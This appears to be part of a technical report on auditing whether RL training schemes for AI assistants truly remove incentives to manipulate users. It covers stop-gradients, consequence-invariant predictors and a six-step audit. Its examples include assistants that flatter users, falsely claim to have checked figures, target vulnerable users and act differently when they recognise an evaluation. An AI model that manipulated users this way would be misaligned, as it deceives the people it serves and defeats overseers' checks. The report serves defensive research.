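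One example applies the symmetry to the predictor itself. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast affects which way it goes. Swapping up and down leaves the prior unchanged, so a consequence-invariant predictor has to treat the two directions alike. It cannot steer the number toward 5 from every starting point, because it would have to steer it just as strongly toward −5. But it could steer the number toward 0, which the swap leaves in place, so the protection depends on which symmetries exist.

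They also suggest a way to use a stop-gradient. The training loss has one part for explaining past data and another for predicting future consequences:

$$J = J_{\text{past}}(Q_{\text{past}}; D_n) + J_{\text{future}}\big(Q_{\text{future}}; \text{sg}(Q_{\text{past}})\big)$$

Here $D_n$ is the fixed dataset, and the stop-gradient keeps errors about the future from altering the predictor's explanation of the past. They have not established that this satisfies the formal requirement. It also has the same weakness as every stop-gradient, because if a developer chose checkpoints by the total loss, the second part would still influence those explanations.

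#### What the theorem assumes

The paper's main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. This means one that would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set threshold, even behind a filter that blocks risky answers. At every training step,

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \cdot R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by training loss. $C_{\text{bad}}$ bounds the factor by which training can increase that share. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ is one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If $C_{\text{bad}}$ is instead a billion, the theorem guarantees nothing because the upper bound on that probability is 1.

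The argument depends mostly on the claim that both numbers are small. The theorem assumes that $C_{\text{bad}}$ exists, and its proof is a short calculation that doesn't use consequence invariance. The invariance is a reason to expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small, because training has no direct signal that would lead it to dangerous predictors. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither number can be computed directly in practice. Testing could show that a proposed value of $R_{\text{shell}}$ is too low, but it could not prove that the value is right.

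The case for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ applies to harms that need many coordinated errors. In one illustration, a chatbot damages the mental health of 100 users over 100 critical turns each, and the predictor has to misjudge all 10,000 turns as safe. Flattery doesn't need coordinated errors, because a single compliment can raise a single rating. The argument is therefore much less reassuring about the everyday manipulation that Williams and colleagues observed.

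The standard also leaves the retraining route partly open, because developers may add the observed effects of one predictor to the next one's dataset as ordinary records of what happened. They may not use those effects to decide which predictor to keep. This restriction prevents selection for influence, but later predictors will still learn from a world that earlier ones have changed.

#### What this leaves for anyone training an agent

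The theorem concerns a predictor, and Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude the safety of agents built around it from its scope. They also say their analysis would not cover a predictor trained through interaction, with feedback on the results. Fornasiere and colleagues apply the neutrality requirement only to the estimator, the part that estimates probabilities. A separate generator proposes hypotheses and explanations more freely for the estimator to check.

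The designer of an advice assistant cannot fully meet the standard, because the training is meant to select answers for what they achieve. The designer can meet a weaker version by deciding which effects may count, such as a corrected error in the business plan, and which may not, such as the user's mood. That decision has to apply wherever a score is used to choose between policies, including in the value function, the choice of checkpoint and the decision to launch.

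A consequence-invariant predictor could supply some of those scores, for example by estimating whether the comments are correct. Its training would not reward it for the effects of its estimates, but the assistant would still be rewarded when those estimates are high. Training the assistant this way would therefore reward any comments whose correctness the predictor overestimates, as training against a frozen judge does.

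## Checking whether the path is really cut

A training scheme can freeze the human model and still give the agent an incentive to manipulate. If a developer cites the freeze as proof that there is no such incentive, a reviewer has to check how the scheme uses the model's predicted reaction. The six steps below begin with reading the code and running the reward function. Training runs come last because they take the most compute.

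Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the reward. It is revealed if the learner would pick up that behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner behaves that way. Inspecting the code and the reward can show that an incentive is present. A trained policy's good behaviour is weaker evidence that the incentive is absent, because the policy may have had too little training or behaved well by chance.

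### 1. Draw every route from action to reward

This step applies the established directed-path criterion of Everitt and colleagues to the whole development process. The diagram includes the action, the predicted reaction, the reward, and everything that uses the reward or the reaction, including people's decisions. PyCID, an open-source Python package, implements these diagrams.

| Route | What to look up | What closes it |
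|---|---|---|
| Same turn | The inputs to the reward function | A baseline reaction |
| Later turns | Whether an action earns credit for later rewards | No credit for later rewards, or a baseline reaction at every later turn |
| Value function | The rewards that developers fitted it to | Fitting it to the replaced rewards |
| Retraining data | Whose ratings the next human model learns from | Ratings from people who have not used the assistant |
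| Checkpoint choice | The score that decides which version to keep | Selecting on the replaced reward |

*MONA* closes the later-turns route by setting the discount factor to zero.

The scheme passes if no path leads from the agent's action, through a human variable the designer wants to protect, to any number used to update or select the policy. The developer's claim fails at the first row of the table because the frozen model still takes the action as input and the reward still depends on the model's output.

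A reviewer who forgets to draw an arrow won't find it by checking the diagram. Everitt and colleagues point out that many arrows follow directly from design choices, which a reviewer can read in the code. The arrows that represent human behaviour are harder to identify. Farquhar and colleagues list finding the right graph among the unsolved problems of their method, since it is unclear how to divide a real person into variables. Causal diagrams are also poorly suited to relationships that change over time, so a reviewer should redraw the diagram whenever the developer refits the human model.

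### 2. Find out how training updates the policy

A stop-gradient matters only if training differentiates the reward, which can be checked in the loss. Training is reward-based if the code multiplies the reward by the log-probability of a sampled action, and it backpropagates through the reward if the code minimises the negative reward directly.

When the code is hard to follow, a developer can compute the policy's gradient twice on the same batch with the same random numbers, once with the predicted reaction detached and once with it attached. In the running example at $a = 1$, backpropagation gives a slope of 0 with the detach and 2 without it. In the two-action example, REINFORCE gives $+0.1$ both times. This comparison follows from the gradient formulas and is not an established test.

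If the gradients with and without the stop-gradient match, the stop-gradient has no effect and can't support a safety claim. If they differ, it removes at least part of the pressure on the agent to influence the modelled human. Freezing the human model's weights doesn't support a safety claim in either case.

The gradients can also match by accident at a point where the human model is flat, so the reviewer should repeat the comparison on many batches. Even a clear difference gives no information about other networks, such as a critic that learns from the reward's values.

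### 3. Compare the automatic derivative with the reward's real slope

Programmers routinely check automatic derivatives against numerical ones to find bugs. PyTorch's *Gradcheck mechanics* (2026) describes the usual method, a central finite difference:

$$\frac{dr}{da} \approx \frac{r(a+\epsilon) - r(a-\epsilon)}{2\epsilon}$$

The right-hand side uses only reward values, so a stop-gradient has no effect on it. In the running example with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the reward is 2.19 at $a = 1.1$ and 1.79 at $a = 0.9$, which gives a slope of 2.

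Using this method to look for a reaction path is a derivation from the toy example, without published validation. It needs a third number, the slope when the reaction stays fixed at whatever value the reward is currently using:

| Version, at $a = 1$ | Automatic derivative | Finite difference | Slope with the reaction held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Stop-gradient | 0 | 2 | 0 |
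| Reaction replacement | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme passes if all three numbers agree. Frozen weights and a stop-gradient both fail this audit. Training still follows the reaction path when the weights are frozen. A stop-gradient prevents that, but the reward's value still depends on the path. A bug-finding tool would pass frozen weights, because the first two numbers match, and would report the stop-gradient as an error.

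The comparison is also useful after training. In the interaction example, stop-gradient training converges to $a = 4/3$, where the automatic derivative is zero but the finite difference is about 0.67, so the reward would still rise if the policy pleased the person more.

For a language assistant, the reviewer can compare the rewards of two complete answers, because text is discrete and the reward has no slope with respect to it. In the two-action example, the flattering answer earns 0.4 more than the honest one, although its quality score is 0.3 lower. After reaction replacement, the flattering answer earns 0.3 less than the honest one, which matches the difference in quality.

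Finite differences only cover actions close to the one tested. If the modelled person is wary until $a = 1.2$ and delighted after that, small steps around $a = 1$ will miss the change. Tools that save time by testing few directions can miss more. JAX checks gradients in a single random direction, and PyTorch has a fast mode that works similarly. If an action has 10,000 numbers and the person reacts to just one of them, with a slope of 2, a random direction of length 1 typically shows a disagreement of about 0.02, which a loose tolerance would hide. PyTorch's default mode tests every input separately, which is slower but safer here. If the human model samples its replies, every evaluation also has to use the same random numbers.

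### 4. Change the reaction and leave the action alone

This step tests the reaction path directly. Score an action as usual, then score it again with the human model reacting to something else:

$$R\big(s, a, H(s, a)\big) \quad \text{and} \quad R\big(s, a, H(s, a')\big)$$

In the running example, suppose the quality check receives $a = 1$ in both runs, but the human model receives $a' = 2$ in the second. The reward rises from 2 to 4, with or without a stop-gradient. After reaction replacement with a default of 0, the reward is 0 in both runs.

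Everitt and colleagues equate an instrumental control incentive with a natural indirect effect, the causal-inference term for the effect a decision has through one chosen variable. The two calls to $R$ measure this effect for one pair of actions. The concept is well established, but its use as an audit step is also this report's own derivation.

The intervention must change only the reaction to the action being scored. Suppose the default action is $a = 1$, and a reviewer raises the human model's slope from 2 to 3 for every input. The baseline reaction then also rises from 2 to 3, which makes a sound scheme appear to fail.

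In a conversation, the reviewer can write two versions of the user's next message, one warm and one flat, that contain the same information. If the judge scores the conversation higher with the warm message, the assistant can gain by making users warmer.

The reviewer should check the final number that scales the policy's update, after the code has added any value estimates, and not only the reward function's output. With the old value function described earlier, the replaced reward for flattery stays at 0.9 whatever the user feels, but the final number still changes with the user's mood.

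A scheme passes if that final number stays the same across many situations, with both better and worse reactions. Testing only better reactions could miss an open path, because a user who already gives 5 out of 5 can't go any higher. Any change in the number shows that the path is open. Strictly, an incentive exists only if the difference appears under every optimal policy, but a developer who claims to have cut the path should see no change at all.

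The intervention covers only the variables the reviewer thought to change. The matching system in the mobile game would also pass this check, even though it still chooses the manipulative match.

### 5. Plant a user who can be manipulated

Training shows what a policy does with an open path. A researcher can give some simulated users a known weakness, train the assistant once with the cut and once without it, and compare how often it exploits the weakness. Williams and colleagues have trained with such users, and Farquhar and colleagues have compared training with and without a cut in a simulated recommender. Nobody appears to have combined the two designs for a language assistant, so this test is only a proposal.

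This check works best with a manipulative action that code can recognise, because language-model judges can miss subtler ones. For example, the advice assistant might falsely claim to have checked the plan's figures against an outside source, and the vulnerable users would rate it higher for this.

Both runs need the same prompts and number of updates, and each should choose its final checkpoint the way the developer would in practice. Williams and colleagues evaluated the checkpoint with the highest reward for this reason. The policy should occasionally produce the planted action before training, or training will have nothing to reinforce. In the two-action example, if the assistant flatters 10% of the time at first, about 66 updates at a step size of 1 raise this to 90% without the cut and lower it to about 4% with the cut.

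The run without the cut checks that the test works. If manipulation doesn't increase in that run, a low rate in the other run isn't evidence that the cut worked. The scheme passes if manipulation rises clearly without the cut and stays at or below its starting rate with it.

#### Why the vulnerable users need their own measurement

An assistant can learn to manipulate users even when only 2% of them reward it, and this will barely change an average over all users. Suppose the assistant makes the false claim to 90% of vulnerable users and 5% of everyone else. The overall rate is 6.7%, compared with 5% for an assistant that treats everyone alike. A random sample of 500 conversations would contain about 34 false claims instead of 25, which could easily be chance. The same sample would include only about ten vulnerable users. Testing the assistant on 100 vulnerable users alone would produce about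 90 false claims instead of 5.

A reviewer can make the comparison more precise by copying each planted user, replacing the trait that makes them vulnerable, and comparing the assistant's answers to the two versions. Williams and colleagues show two conversation openings that differ only in the user's character traits, and the same model responds to them very differently. Removing explicit labels such as "gullible" from the training data would not prevent targeting, because Williams and colleagues got the same result without telling the model that these users were gullible.

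They also note that a search for such behaviour has to use inputs like those from training, which normally only the developer has. An outside reviewer therefore needs access to the training prompts or has to rely on the developer to run the search.

A planted user reveals only the planted weakness. The result can also be ambiguous if manipulation rises in both runs. The cut may be leaking, in which case step 4 should find the leak, or the reward may favour the harmful action for another reason. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of content that interests a user most and also happens to radicalise them. They call a part of the environment stable if actions that aren't aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm, and compare it to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right spots but not when someone fumbles with it. One bad result can show that a system isn't stable, but proving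 stability is much harder.

### 6. Test for consequence-blindness

A system is consequence-blind if it doesn't choose its outputs for the effects they will have. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes this from not thinking ahead. A language model that predicts the next move in a chess game benefits from thinking about later moves, even if its prediction has no effect on the game. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) uses the same word for a defect in which a model reacts to alarming wording in a request and overlooks what its answer would lead to. The audit concerns the first meaning, in which blindness is desirable.

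The check builds on Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against its own previous move and a consequence-blind learner should defect. Their test evaluates learning algorithms, but a language model already has behavioural tendencies before the test begins and must be told the goal.

One option is to explain the payoffs in a prompt and say that only the current round counts, but prompts about the future have unpredictable effects. *Coopshift* (2026) gave models from seven families the same record of past play and told them either that this was the final round, or that there was a 99% chance of another and they should maximise long-run points. The change raised or lowered cooperation depending on the game and the checkpoint. If a prompted model cooperates, it may be considering the future or simply responding oddly to the instructions.

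The better option is to fine-tune the model on the game, with reward for the current round only, and see what it learns. Persistent cooperation would be more worrying here, because each cooperative move costs the model 0.5 in immediate reward. This version appears to be untried, and it has several weaknesses:

- The model may cooperate because it is imitating cooperative people in its training data.
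- It may recognise the test, since the original paper is probably in that data too, and behave differently because of it.
- The training may change the model. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, rewarded a model for its payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent. It learned to defect, and it also became more selfish in other tasks, such as deciding how to split money with someone. A developer should therefore run the test on a copy and discard the copy afterwards.

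Unfamiliar versions of the game can help rule out imitation and recognition as reasons a model cooperates. Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) changed the payoffs and the names of the moves in the prisoner's dilemma to separate reasoning from memorised patterns. They found limits in how well language models respond to changed incentives, so a model that cooperates in a disguised game may just have misunderstood it.

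A control game in which a coin flip replaces the model's previous move, so that cooperating no longer improves the next round, would separate these explanations better. If the model cooperates because it imitates or misunderstands, it should cooperate about equally in both games. If it cooperates mainly in the original game, the effect on the next round is probably the reason. This control is also a derivation, though it has the same purpose as context swapping.

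The training method passes if the model learns to defect in both games. It fails if the model cooperates more often than it defects in the original game and cooperates clearly less often in the control. The test should include the developer's whole pipeline, because Krueger and colleagues found that adding an outer loop can make a passing method fail.

An assistant that ignores the future can still flatter the user for a good rating in the current turn, so a pass is evidence only about later turns, retraining and selection between versions. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* says that a short-sighted training goal doesn't guarantee a short-sighted model. It also says that the assumptions behind consequence-blindness partly fail when models train on text that other language models have produced or influenced.

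*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) uses a newer method to test what a trained model is aiming for. The method changes the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents. If the documents say only that the grader likes a certain programming style, a model that adopts the style may be trying to please the grader, or may assume that users like it too. To separate these explanations, the method creates a conflict between what the grader rewards and what other people want. According to the paper, the same approach could measure many other tendencies that are hard to test because models recognise evaluations. A reviewer could use it to test whether an assistant follows its beliefs about a rating model when they conflict with the user's interests. Because the test examines the finished assistant, it would not show which part of the training scheme was responsible.

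### Which operations support the claim

The table assumes that the designer has listed the human variables to protect and that the code computes the baseline without using the action.

| Operation | Training family | Does selection for influence remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | Either | Yes, in full |
| Stop-gradient | Backpropagated | Partly, if the action and the reaction interact in the reward or a critic learns from its values |
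| Stop-gradient | Reward-based | Yes, in full |
| Reaction replacement in every score that training uses | Either | Not through the listed variables, but possibly through others that move with them |
| Any of these, with checkpoints chosen on the original reward | Either | Yes, through the choice of checkpoint |
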